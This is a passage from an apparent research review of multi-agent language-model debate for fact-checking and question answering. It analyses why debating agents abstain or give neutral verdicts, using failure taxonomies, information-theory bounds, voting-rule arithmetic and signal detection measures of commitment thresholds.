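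The groups gave a wrong final answer on 3,543 tasks. Of these debates, 3,211 lasted more than one round, and Pitre and colleagues sorted their failures into categories. A debate could receive several labels. A language model did most of the labeling. It scored 0.84 for the detailed categories when compared with human labels on a sample of 200 debates, where 1 would mean no missed or mistaken labels.

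One category, failure to recover after an unknown answer, covers debates in which at least one agent outputs UNKNOWN or abstains and the group does not reach a substantive answer afterwards. It includes 739 debates, or 23% of the failures. Much more often, agents kept reasoning from a mistaken framing after someone had corrected it (62.1% of failed debates) or settled on an answer too early (59.6%). In this collection, groups failed more often by agreeing on something wrong than by getting stuck on "unknown".

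Individual unknown answers were common, however, and appeared in 46.3% of debates. Half of the agents that gave one still had no answer in the next round. The rates varied widely between tasks:

| Dataset | Debates with an unknown answer | Blank responses among the unknowns | Agent still unknown in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 25.0% | 54.2% | 25.0% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 39.9% | 49.8% | 39.3% |
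| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.7% | 19.6% | 36.4% |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 42.8% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 49.8% | 10.2% | 89.3% |
| Musique (linked facts) | 67.2% | 46.6% | 60.0% |

More than a third of all unknown answers were blank. A blank may come from a technical fault or a model that stopped too soon, so it is weak evidence of caution. About half contained reasoning but no final answer, which looks more like real indecision. On MedQA this was by far the most common form of unknown answer, and an agent that started undecided almost always stayed undecided. Even so, 58–65% of MedQA debates ended in a correct answer, depending on the set-up. One agent's persistent "unknown" therefore doesn't amount to a neutral verdict from the group.

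Some of these unknown answers were probably justified. In the question-only runs, agents received no documents and were instructed to choose the best short answer even if they were unsure. Groups in these runs answered only 12–18% of Musique questions correctly. An agent that replied "unknown" disobeyed the instruction, but its reply was often more appropriate than a guess. The taxonomy cannot classify such replies as appropriate because every question has a definite reference answer and the collection includes only wrong final answers.

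A smaller sample suggests that persistent abstention does not reliably distinguish incorrect debates from correct ones. To train an early-warning model, Pitre and colleagues paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect debates on the same questions. An annotating model without access to the outcomes looked for agents that abstained and later either abstained again or copied another agent's answer without engaging with its evidence. This definition is broader than the one in the taxonomy because it includes agents that adopt a peer's answer. The model found the pattern in 92 of the 299 debates it could classify, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones.

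### Early agreement and larger teams

Unknown answers also tended to follow premature consensus, in which agents agree without independently checking the answer. Among failed debates with premature consensus, 25.5% later failed to recover after an unknown answer. Pitre and colleagues found that this was 1.35 times the rate in debates that had reached the same round without premature consensus, a ratio they call the lift. This implies a rate of about 19% in those debates.

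That association is modest compared with, for example, the lift of 2.79 for ignoring a tool's result after premature consensus. Pitre and colleagues warn that the sequence does not establish a cause, and difficult questions could produce both hasty agreement and unknown answers.

Team size appeared to have a larger effect. In 37.3% of failed debates with seven agents, the team did not recover after an "unknown" answer, compared with 20.9% of other failed debates. When Pitre and colleagues compared teams of three and seven on the same questions, the larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but failed more often after an abstention, and the overall failure rate did not improve significantly.

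Part of this increase may be arithmetic, because a single abstaining agent is enough to start the pattern and a larger team has more agents who might abstain. As a rough illustration, suppose that each agent independently has a probability *p* of triggering the failure. The rate for a team of *n* agents is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the 20.9% came entirely from teams of three, *p* would be 7.5%, and the formula would predict 42% for teams of seven. If it came entirely from teams of five, the formula would predict 28%. The observed 37.3% lies between these values, so extra reluctance in larger groups isn't needed to explain the increase. However, the formula ignores the influence that agents have on one another.

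The larger teams also included models that the smaller teams lacked. A typical team of three combined two Llama models with Mistral, the five-agent teams added GPT-OSS and Gemma, and the seven-agent teams added Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B. If one of the added models gave unknown answers especially often, that alone would raise the rate, whatever the number of agents.

### The effect of supplying evidence

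Pitre and colleagues compared debates with and without access to retrieved evidence on HotpotQA and Musique, using the same questions and team sizes. In this comparison, the study's clearest controlled result, retrieval reduced the rate of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4%, a drop of 38.2 percentage points (95% CI 32.7 to 43.8). No change in team size, roles or hierarchy had a comparable effect.

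This comparison isolates the effect of evidence well, but both arms are debates, so it doesn't measure how debate compares with a single agent. It also counts all kinds of wrong answers together. Pitre and colleagues observed that persistent unknown answers seemed most common when agents had only the question, and that agents with tools or assigned roles were more likely to recover. This is consistent with many agents abstaining because they lack information. A test for a non-committal default would also need to count how often agents stay undecided after receiving a document that answers the question.

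### Doubts that grow during a debate

Longer discussion can create doubts about an answer that was already correct. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *L-MAD*, using questions about the Japanese Civil Code. The agents read one or more articles and decided whether a legal statement followed from them. They had to answer yes or no, so they could not give a neutral verdict, but they could express hesitation during the discussion.

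Debate helped one model and hurt another. Averaged over three years of questions, Qwen3 8B scored 89.4% when three agents debated and then voted, compared with 83.0% for a majority vote over three independent answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same debate lowered the score from 73.1% to 68.5%. When the Llama agents had to debate until they agreed, the score was lower still, at 64.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues found expressions of hesitation ten times more often in the failed debates of weaker models than in those of more capable ones. They describe a chain in which one agent raises a mistaken reservation and its peers treat it as a fact. But the comparison covers only failed debates, and weaker models may also hedge more in successful ones, so it does not show that hesitation led to the errors. The transcript they give as an example of the chain contains no hesitation. The first agent misread an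 article on waiving a deadline, and the other two immediately agreed.

A second transcript shows growing doubt more clearly. The statement was that someone who holds real estate as a pledge for a debt pays the property's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. The article supplied to the agents assigns these costs to the holder, and all three agents correctly answered yes in the first round. In the second round, one agent objected that the article has no exception for contracts. The others accepted the objection, and the group switched to no.

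The objection has some force, because the exception is missing from the supplied text. In a system with four verdicts, the same reasoning could easily have led to "not enough evidence". A debater told to criticise will find this kind of gap in most claims, whether or not it matters.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the length of the debate, running Qwen3 8B with two to five agents for one to five rounds. Accuracy tended to fall with more rounds and rise slightly with more agents. Because the experimenters set the number of rounds, the fall can't be due to difficult questions receiving longer debates, as it might be in DebateCV, so it is better evidence that additional discussion can itself reduce accuracy. But the agents could only answer yes or no, so we don't know how many of those that answered wrongly would have chosen a neutral verdict if offered one.

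## Why debate pushes agents towards neutral answers

Debating a fixed packet adds no evidence, however many arguments the agents make. In the Eastmere example, the second round gave the moderator new arguments about the same two passages, but none could show how the council had voted. One explanation for why agents default to non-committal answers builds on this lack of new evidence. Other explanations are that discussion changes how much evidence agents require, that moderators avoid contradicting either debater, and that designers choose roles, instructions and voting rules that make neutral verdicts likely.

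### Talk cannot add evidence

The limit on discussion follows from a theorem about information. The *mutual information* I(A; B) measures how much B reveals about A on average, and it is zero if B reveals nothing. Suppose that A influences C only through B. Then C cannot reveal more about A than B does:

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B).

This is the data processing inequality, which *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) uses to analyse groups of agents. It applies to a debate in three steps:

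1. Let *Y* be the truth about the claim, *E* the packet, *M* what the models remember from training, and *T* the transcript of the debate.
2. No agent observes *Y* directly. Everything the agents write depends on the packet, their memory and chance, so *Y* influences *T* only through *E* and *M*.
3. Therefore I(*Y*; *T*) ≤ I(*Y*; *E*, *M*).

The same ceiling applies to any verdict a moderator draws from the transcript and the packet. This assumes nobody runs a new search during the debate. In a homogeneous panel, where all agents run on the same model, they also have the same knowledge from training, although one may recall a fact that another missed.

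Suppose that 60% of councils with a record like Eastmere's went on to adopt the ban, and that the agents have no other evidence. Agents that take a side will then be right at most 60% of the time on average, however long they debate.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) derives a stricter result for debates in which the agents share one model, have equal weight in the outcome, see the packet only at the start, and base each later answer only on the previous round's answers. In these debates, the information that the answers carry about the packet can stay the same or shrink from round to round, but it can't grow, as when people retell a story without rereading it. In Shin's test on 300 scientific claims, a DebateCV set-up kept 88% of the accuracy of a baseline without debate, but its score for how well the reasoning matched the evidence fell by 43%.

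Shin acknowledges that the stricter result does not hold if the agents can reread the packet in every round. In the prompts that He and colleagues published for DebateCV, both debaters and the moderator have the evidence in their opening instructions, so the theorem may not explain the drop that Shin measured.

Even the basic ceiling matters less than it seems, because a first answer usually falls well short of it. DebateCV's tests included the claim that, under New Zealand's Abortion Act, nobody has to give medical care to a baby who survives an abortion. Two single-agent systems accepted the claim because parliament had rejected amendments that would have added such a duty. In the debate, the negative debater pointed out that the Act already contained the duty, which made the amendments redundant, and the moderator correctly answered "refuted". The debate added no evidence to the packet,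 but it brought out a provision that both single agents had overlooked.

The inequality also doesn't determine which verdict a system will choose. A program that always answers "refuted" gives no more information about the truth than one that always answers "not enough evidence", since both give none. If a system swapped those two labels in all its verdicts, the mutual information would stay the same. Agents with little evidence can abstain or guess, and the search agents that Shao and colleagues tested often guessed. The argument does explain why more rounds of debate can't settle a claim when a neutral verdict is warranted.

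### Beliefs that stay level on average

A second theoretical result comes from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which models how agents respond to one another's answers. In its model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and the larger an answer's weight, the more likely the agent is to give it. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

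Let *S* be the sum of an agent's weights and *p* its probability of giving the correct answer, so the correct answer has weight *Sp*. The agent now reads *n* answers. If the agents who wrote them have the same average probability *p* of being right, it can expect *np* of the answers to be correct. Its expected new probability is then

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A process like this is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. For example, an agent with weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one has *p* = 0.6. If it reads five answers, on average three will be correct, which would bring the weights to 6 and 4 and leave *p* at 0.6. But it might read four correct answers, raising *p* to 0.7, or only two, lowering *p* to 0.5. Debate can therefore change many individual answers without improving accuracy on average.

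Choi and colleagues compared debate among five agents with a majority vote over the agents' first answers on seven benchmarks. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the vote averaged 76.9% accuracy and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly level from round to round, as the model predicts.

The model's main weakness is that its agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the arithmetic example from Du and colleagues, one agent's correct working helped the other find its mistake, and a count of answers can't represent that. Reasons can also mislead. On an arithmetic benchmark, single Qwen agents were right 81.4% of the time, but after three rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses, their majority vote was right only 67% of the time. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with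 beliefs that stay level.

The algebra is also the same for correct and incorrect answers. If "not enough evidence" is one of the options and every agent starts with the same probability of choosing it, the average probability should stay constant too. A steady rise in neutral answers among peers would therefore count against the model. It would mean that something in the discussion gives doubts more influence than their number warrants.

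### A threshold that moves during discussion

Debate could push agents towards neutral answers by changing their commitment threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they accept a claim. An agent that has just read three objections may require stronger evidence, and one that has read a good defence may accept weaker evidence, even if neither has learned anything new about the claim.

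*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied this with a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents. A sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. They answered independently, read one another's arguments, and answered again. A fixed program then combined their verdicts. The panel judged 1,950 examples from six datasets, each in all six speaking orders.

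The second round added little new material. Ji measured how far each second-round argument was from the first-round material using embeddings, which represent texts numerically so that those with similar meanings lie close together. Across about 61,000 arguments, the median distance was 0.068, and only 5% exceeded 0.347. The median distance from the agent's own first argument was larger, at 0.145, so agents probably took some of their new material from their peers. This measure can miss a small but decisive change, such as a corrected date, but the results fit the view that agents mostly reweighed points already raised.

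Ji also compared the panel's verdicts with those of a single agent. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (edited Wikipedia facts) | +18.0 | −1.1 | +8.5 |
| RAGTruth (errors in generated text) | −6.7 | +10.7 | +2.0 |
| WiCE (detailed Wikipedia claims) | −8.0 | +4.1 | −2.0 |
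| SciFact (scientific claims) | −7.1 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| HaluEval (made-up answers) | +2.4 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Composed (four WiCE claims joined) | +3.6 | +0.3 | +2.0 |

Ji concludes that debate mainly recalibrates existing judgements. The RAGTruth and WiCE results fit this well, because one kind of error fell as the other rose. On RAGTruth, for example, the panel rejected more unsupported claims than the single agent did but accepted fewer supported ones. VitaminC fits less well, since the panel accepted far more supported claims and still rejected almost as many unsupported ones. That looks more like the panel was better at telling the two apart. On SciFact the panel did worse on both kinds of claim, which suggests it was worse at telling them apart.

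More seriously, the single agent was GPT-5 mini, a different model from the panel's. The table therefore compares two models as well as two procedures, and the difference in models alone could account for the shifts. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent instead, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 behind on VitaminC, and from 2 points ahead to 2.3 behind on RAGTruth.

Comparing speaking orders gives better evidence because the model, roles and evidence stay the same. Panels tended to reject claims when the sceptic spoke first and accept them when the advocate did. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order. Since the order adds no evidence, discussion does seem able to move the threshold, but in either direction.

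Discussion can also help. In another test on WiCE, agents scored 83.6% when they could see the full history of the previous round and 78.8% when Ji hid it. The model was again the same in both conditions, and the difference would be hard to explain if discussion only made agents more cautious.

These results are only indirect evidence about neutral verdicts, because Ji's datasets have just two labels, and "not grounded" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open. A panel that rejects more claims may be finding more contradictions or more gaps. Some of the caution was also present without debate. On the Composed dataset, where all four parts of a claim must hold, the single agent accepted 0.2% of the fully supported claims and the panel accepted 3.8%.

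### A moderator between opposed debaters

He and colleagues suggest that the neutral verdicts in DebateCV may also come from a conformity bias in language models, which leads the moderator to avoid contradicting either debater. A neutral verdict would then be a compromise that rejects neither side outright.

In a competitive debate, the debaters' roles require them to disagree, so the moderator can learn about the claim only from the quality of their arguments. A moderator that treats the disagreement itself as a sign of uncertainty will lean towards neutral verdicts even on claims that the evidence settles.

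If compromise were the main cause of neutral answers, most of them would probably be "conflicting evidence", since that label gives both sides some credit. In the 2025 version of the paper, the untrained Llama moderator did overuse that label most. In the 2026 version, it overused "not enough evidence" more, with a false positive rate of 25.0%, compared with 6.3% for "conflicting evidence". The later figures fit a moderator that focuses too much on missing evidence at least as well as one that compromises.

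Studies of peer debate show that agents sometimes abandon correct answers after reading other agents' answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Agents switched from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse. The accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on the general-knowledge questions. In one debate, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered that a concert hall can also serve as a theatre, but changed its answer to "university building" after a peer stressed how versatile concert halls are.

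Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made the models too agreeable, but they did not test this. Their count of switches is weak evidence for it, because random switching would look much like conformity. An agent that is usually right has more correct answers to lose than wrong answers to fix. If it is right on 80 of 100 questions and changes 10% of its answers at random, it loses about eight correct answers and gains at most two.

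Newer models may also hold their positions more firmly. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees that included GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8 27B debated 50 questions of political and social opinion. An agent's last answer matched its first in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee. The agreement that agents expressed varied much more with their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 9.5–19.3% when told to be hostile. Opinion questions have no evidence packet and no correct answer, so the models might yield more readily to a peer who quotes a document. Still, these results are a reason not to infer conformity from a polite transcript.

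Neither study offers a close parallel to a moderator. A peer that conforms adopts another agent's answer, which leads to a neutral verdict only if that answer was neutral. DebateCV's moderator reads two debaters who have each taken a side, so it has no shared answer to adopt. None of these experiments measured the reluctance to overrule anyone that He and colleagues describe.

The success of their training doesn't show what causes the neutral verdicts either. The moderator learned from human annotators' verdicts, which are rarely neutral, so the training would have discouraged neutral verdicts whether they came from conformity, a high threshold or a literal reading of the instructions.

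A direct test would keep the model, evidence and arguments fixed and change only how the arguments are presented to the moderator. The moderator could read them once as speeches by two opposed debaters and once as unsigned notes on the claim's strengths and weaknesses. If the moderator tends to avoid contradicting the debaters, the notes should produce fewer neutral verdicts. Ji tried something similar with peer agents by making them anonymous, which changed accuracy by no more than one or two points on three datasets. That result is of limited use here because a fixed program, not a language model, gave the panel's verdict.

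### Roles and instructions that favour caution

Designers often write a preference for neutral verdicts into the prompts. In Jeong, Choi and colleagues' *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. The prompt tells each debater to output "NOT ENOUGH INFO" if the evidence is unclear or inconsistent. It doesn't ask them to first check whether one of the conflicting sources is outdated or unreliable.

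The debaters are also told to reach a consensus. Because they read different documents, their evidence will sometimes conflict, and both can then accept "NOT ENOUGH INFO" without conceding the point. If they agree on an answer that scores well enough for relevance and faithfulness to the documents, the debate ends and the judge never reviews the answer.

In DebateCV, the moderator's instructions also favour neutral verdicts. They require full support or direct contradiction for any other verdict, and they tell the moderator to note missing evidence after every round. To request another round, the moderator must explain why further evidence is needed, although the debaters cannot obtain any. By the time it gives a verdict on a difficult claim, it may have listed gaps several times without being asked which ones matter.

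The best evidence that prompt wording matters comes from Ji, who used an automated search to rewrite the agents' prompts while keeping the model, evidence and voting rule fixed. The most successful rewrite instructed the sceptic not to reject valid paraphrases and inferences, and to answer "not grounded" instead of abstaining when support was missing. On 120 new examples, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2%. The new prompt corrected seven answers, all of which had been abstentions, and made no correct answer wrong.

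Ji calls the result exploratory because it was the best of seven alternatives and the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for that. The scoring also favoured the change, since every abstention counted as an error, so replacing one with a verdict could not lower the score, and "not grounded" was the official label for claims with missing support. The experiment still shows that a few words in one agent's prompt can turn a group's abstentions into decisions without any new evidence.

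However, every version of the prompts failed on the same 49 of the 120 examples, and in 40 of these the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported. Instructions that encourage neutrality do not always work either. The judges in Xu's study had detailed guidance on when to answer "conflicting evidence" but still took a side on many claims with that label. The effect of a prompt evidently depends on the model.

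### How voting rules turn hesitation into neutral verdicts

The aggregation rule can make a group more or less neutral than its members. Suppose that three agents check a claim, that each commits to an answer with probability 0.6 and is neutral otherwise, and that those who commit all take the same side. If the agents decide independently, a majority rule yields a decision whenever at least two of them commit:

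3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

A rule that requires unanimity yields a decision only when all three commit:

0.6³ = 0.216.

The same three agents therefore decide 64.8% of claims when at least two must agree, and 21.6% when all three must. Both figures fall if the agents sometimes disagree about which side is right. For example, if each agent answers "supported" with probability 0.45, "refuted" with probability 0.15 and a neutral verdict with probability 0.4, at least two agree on a side 48.6% of the time, and all three agree on one 9.5% of the time.

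Majority voting amplifies whatever most agents tend to do, including hesitating. If each of three independent agents commits to an answer with probability 0.4, at least two commit only 35.2% of the time, so the group is more hesitant than any of its members.

These figures change if the agents tend to hesitate on the same claims. If all three always commit or hesitate together, the group behaves like one agent and the rule makes no difference. The table also shows an intermediate case with a correlation of 0.5, in which the agents act as one agent on half of the claims and independently on the rest.

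| Each agent commits | Rule | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | Majority | 64.8% | 62.4% | 60% |
| 60% of the time | Unanimity | 21.6% | 40.8% | 60% |
| 40% of the time | Majority | 35.2% | 37.6% | 40% |
| 40% of the time | Unanimity | 6.4% | 23.2% | 40% |

Agents that share a model and a packet are unlikely to be independent. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, derive a simple formula for how shared evidence correlates agents' errors. If a share ρ of each agent's error comes from common evidence and the rest from evidence that only it has read, and both sources of error vary equally, the correlation is

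ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²).

This gives 0.5 when half of the error is shared and 1 when all of it is. Real panels are less uniform, because roles and chance also affect the answers. All three agents in Ji's panel read the same evidence, yet the correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.29 on WiCE to 0.98 on Composed. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's varied less, from 0.67 to 0.93. Because these correlations are between errors, they only roughly indicate how often the agents would hesitate together.

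The order in which a program applies its rules also matters. Ji's program first looks for two agents with the same verdict. If it finds none, the sceptic can use a veto to make the result "not grounded". If the sceptic doesn't use it, the program abstains. The advocate and the domain expert can therefore outvote the sceptic when they agree. If the program applied the veto first, the sceptic alone could block any claim. Pavlíček and colleagues' rule likewise favours the cautious answer, "not enough information", but only when the votes are tied.

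Discussion tends to make agents more alike, which can change a group's verdicts even if no agent becomes more cautious. Suppose three agents each commit 60% of the time before a debate, independently of one another. Afterwards each still commits 60% of the time, as the martingale model would predict, but they now all commit or hesitate together. Under majority rule, the group would look slightly more evasive, reaching a decision 60% of the time instead of 64.8%. If decisions had to be unanimous, it would look far more decisive, rising from 21.6% to 60%.

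## Accuracy: deciding less often is not deciding better

A higher commitment threshold prevents some wrong decisions but also some correct ones, and the correct decisions lost may outnumber the errors avoided. Measuring its effect on accuracy requires knowing both how often a system decides and how often its decisions are right.

### Coverage and accuracy on decided claims

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) pairs it with risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Accuracy on the answered questions alone is misleading, because a system that answers only its easiest question can score 100%. The paper therefore compares two systems' error rates at matched coverage, adjusting one system's threshold until both answer the same number of questions.

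The choice of accuracy measure can change which system looks better. The fact-checker in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) decided 89 of 95 claims and left the other 6 to human reviewers. It was right on 87 of the claims it decided (97.8%), but its accuracy falls to 91.6% if each deferral counts as an error. A retrieval baseline in the same paper had higher standard accuracy.

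In claim verification a neutral verdict can itself be correct, so the total has two parts:

correct verdicts = correct decisions + correct neutral verdicts.

A system that is reluctant to decide gains accuracy on claims that lack evidence but loses it on claims that have enough. The net effect depends on how many claims really lack evidence and how many of the decisions it avoided would have been right.

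### Three procedures on the same evidence

The fixed-evidence study by Pavlíček and colleagues allows this comparison because every procedure read the same packets. It used 300 AVeriTeC claims. The reference verdict was "supported" for 105 of them, "refuted" for 105, "not enough evidence" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45, so always giving the same answer would score at most 35%. Each packet held the annotators' questions and answers for the claim, plus distractors, which are similar items written for other claims. Most packets had eight passages, and no procedure could search for more.

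In the simplest procedure, a single judge read the packet and chose one of the four verdicts. The second procedure took the majority vote from five readings by the same judge, with the packet reordered for each.

In the third procedure, the Tribunal, an "advocate" looked for the strongest case that the evidence allowed, and a "challenger" looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both supported their findings with quotations, and code checked that these appeared in the passage. An auditor then read the quotations without knowing which role had proposed them or which side they were meant to support. The code admitted a finding only if the auditor read it the same way as the proposer and no other rule blocked it. If any findings were admitted, the hearing ended in a certificate, which is a verdict with its quotations attached. Otherwise, it ended in an abstention. Unlike debaters,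 the advocate and the challenger never answered each other.

In the table, "Decisions" includes verdicts of "conflicting evidence", which Pavlíček and colleagues count as decided. They score a Tribunal abstention as "not enough evidence".

| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Decisions | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Correct "not enough evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 153 (75%) | 50 | 33 |
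| Judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 118 (81%) | 28 | 38 |
| Judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 121 (76%) | 38 | 36 |
| Judge, Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 79 | 57 (72%) | 22 | 42 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 163 (77%) | 49 | 33 |
| Tribunal, 9B in all roles | 164 | 166 | 130 (78%) | 36 | 34 |
| Tribunal, 9B with 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 118 (79%) | 31 | 35 |

When it decided, the 27B judge was right more often than the 9B judge, but it decided on 57 fewer claims. It made 35 fewer correct decisions and 22 fewer wrong ones, and gave only five more correct neutral verdicts. Almost all of the loss was on supported claims, where it was right on 44 and the 9B judge on 72. On refuted claims, they were right on 73 and 74. The bacon claim is typical, since the larger judge did not decide because the passage didn't name the two men.

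A judge that decides less often is not necessarily more careful. The Nemotron judge decided on only 79 claims and still had the lowest accuracy on the claims it decided.

Voting was the only procedure that beat the single 9B judge. Its gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% CI 0.3 to 6.7) is small, given that changing the order of passages alone altered the correctness of 8% of verdicts. The Tribunal used about as many tokens per claim as the vote (17,244 against 18,678) but scored 10.7 points lower.

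### Where the Tribunal lost correct verdicts

The 9B Tribunal reached 22 fewer correct verdicts than its own judge. It did somewhat better than the judge on the 166 claims it certified, getting 130 right to the judge's 121. But it abstained on another 132 claims, where abstaining was correct on only 34 and the judge was right on 63. The remaining two verdicts in the deficit come from failed hearings on claims that the judge got right.

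Part of the loss comes from the 45 conflicting claims in the sample. The Tribunal could certify "conflicting evidence" only if the auditor admitted findings on both sides, which happened in 2 of the 958 certificates issued across the study, so it had almost no chance of getting these claims right. But the 9B judge got only seven of them right, so they explain less than a third of the gap.

More often, the proposers put forward findings that the auditor didn't confirm. In the 9B Tribunal, they proposed 388 findings, and the code admitted 208. The auditor marked the quotations as establishing neither side for 129 of the others and as supporting the opposite side for 27. It agreed with the proposer on the remaining 24, but a rule in the code blocked them.

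Such a rule led to an abstention on the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP. Three passages put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the judges, working alone, answered "refuted". In the Tribunal that used the 27B model throughout, both proposers quoted the three figures as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed. But the auditor recorded the period of the comparison as 2017–2020, and a rule required that period to appear in the claim, which gives no date. The code therefore rejected the finding, and the Tribunal abstained. All the other Tribunals also abstained on this claim.

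The rule has a sensible purpose, because a figure for one year doesn't refute a claim about another. But no figure here was close to 24%, so a person would have seen that the exact year hardly mattered.

Validation rules like the one in the Labor Day case can also make a single judge less accurate. In the retrieval study by Pavlíček and colleagues, such rules reduced a 9B judge's correct verdicts on 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65. The most harmful rule required a second review of claims that report what somebody said. It misclassified "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb of speech, and the system lost a correct verdict as a result.

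The choice of proposer model made little difference to the outcome. Hearings with the same auditor but different proposers ended the same way on 85–95% of the claims, compared with 72–75% for hearings with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes. With 9B proposers, the 27B auditor admitted 68 supporting findings and the 9B auditor admitted 106. The auditor was about as non-committal as the same model had been as a judge, so adding other roles did not remove this tendency.

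### Decisions without the evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran two judges and two Tribunals on packets from which they had removed the annotated evidence, leaving only distractors. Abstaining is the best response to most of these packets. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge decided 21. The all-9B Tribunal issued certificates for 38, and the Tribunal with the 27B auditor issued them for 25.

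One certificate concerned the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage written for an unrelated news story attributed a statement to "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed, taking the website to be the source of the statement about vegans. The quotation was genuine and the roles agreed, so the code certified "refuted". In the packet, only the number 365 connected the website to the claim. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation, and both judges abstained.

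Some decisions in this condition did have a basis. Between 63% and 81% matched the reference verdict, depending on the procedure. Some distractors were relevant to the claim, and a model may also have learned the facts in training. The counts are therefore an upper limit on how often each procedure reached a verdict without support.

However, distractors from other claims may be easy to dismiss. In the retrieval study, Pavlíček and colleagues tested a 9B judge on 65 claims from Wikipedia-based datasets with the reference verdict "not enough information". When the judge searched small collections that often held nothing about the claim's subject, it was right on 49. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject and was right on only 14, because it took a side on nearly all the others. Abstaining is harder when the evidence is on topic but does not settle the claim than when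 the evidence is about something else.

### Telling discrimination from reluctance

The 27B judge decided less often both with the evidence and without it. Signal detection theory, a statistical method from the study of perception, can show whether a system like this is better at recognising sufficient evidence or merely decides less often. It assumes that the system rates the strength of the evidence in each packet and decides only if the rating exceeds a threshold. The ratings vary, but they are higher on average when the evidence is sufficient.

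Let *H* be the share of claims decided with the evidence and *F* the share decided without it. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) ≈ 1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the two standard formulas to language models:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first measures discrimination as the distance between the average impressions in the two conditions. The second gives the commitment threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a higher value means the system is more reluctant to commit.

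Pavlíček and colleagues do not calculate these values, but their counts are enough to do so. For the 9B judge, *H* = 203/300 = 67.7% and *F* = 43/300 = 14.3%, which gives

*d′* = 0.458 − (−1.066) = 1.52

*c* = −½ (0.458 − 1.066) = 0.30.

| Procedure | Decides with evidence | Decides without evidence | Discrimination *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 67.7% | 14.3% | 1.52 | 0.30 |
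| 27B judge | 48.7% | 7.0% | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| 9B Tribunal | 55.3% | 12.7% | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 9B Tribunal, 27B auditor | 49.7% | 8.3% | 1.37 | 0.70 |

The two judges are about equally good at telling the packets apart. Their discrimination differs by 0.08, which is less than the standard error of either value (about 0.12). Their thresholds differ by 0.45, several times the uncertainty. If the 9B judge had kept the same discrimination but raised its threshold until it decided on only 146 claims with the evidence, the model predicts that it would have decided on about 18 without the evidence, and the 27B judge decided on 21. A higher threshold is therefore enough to explain why the larger judge looks more careful without the evidence.

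The Tribunals' discrimination is slightly lower than the judges', so there is no sign here that the procedure improved it, but the differences are too small to show that the procedure reduced it.

These calculations treat every packet with annotated evidence as sufficient, although 45 of the claims have "not enough evidence" as their reference verdict. Deciding on those claims is an error even with the full packet. Excluding them from the first condition raises all four values of *d′* by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 and doesn't change their order. The method also doesn't account for whether a decision was right, so a judge that reliably noticed sufficient evidence and then misread it would still score well.

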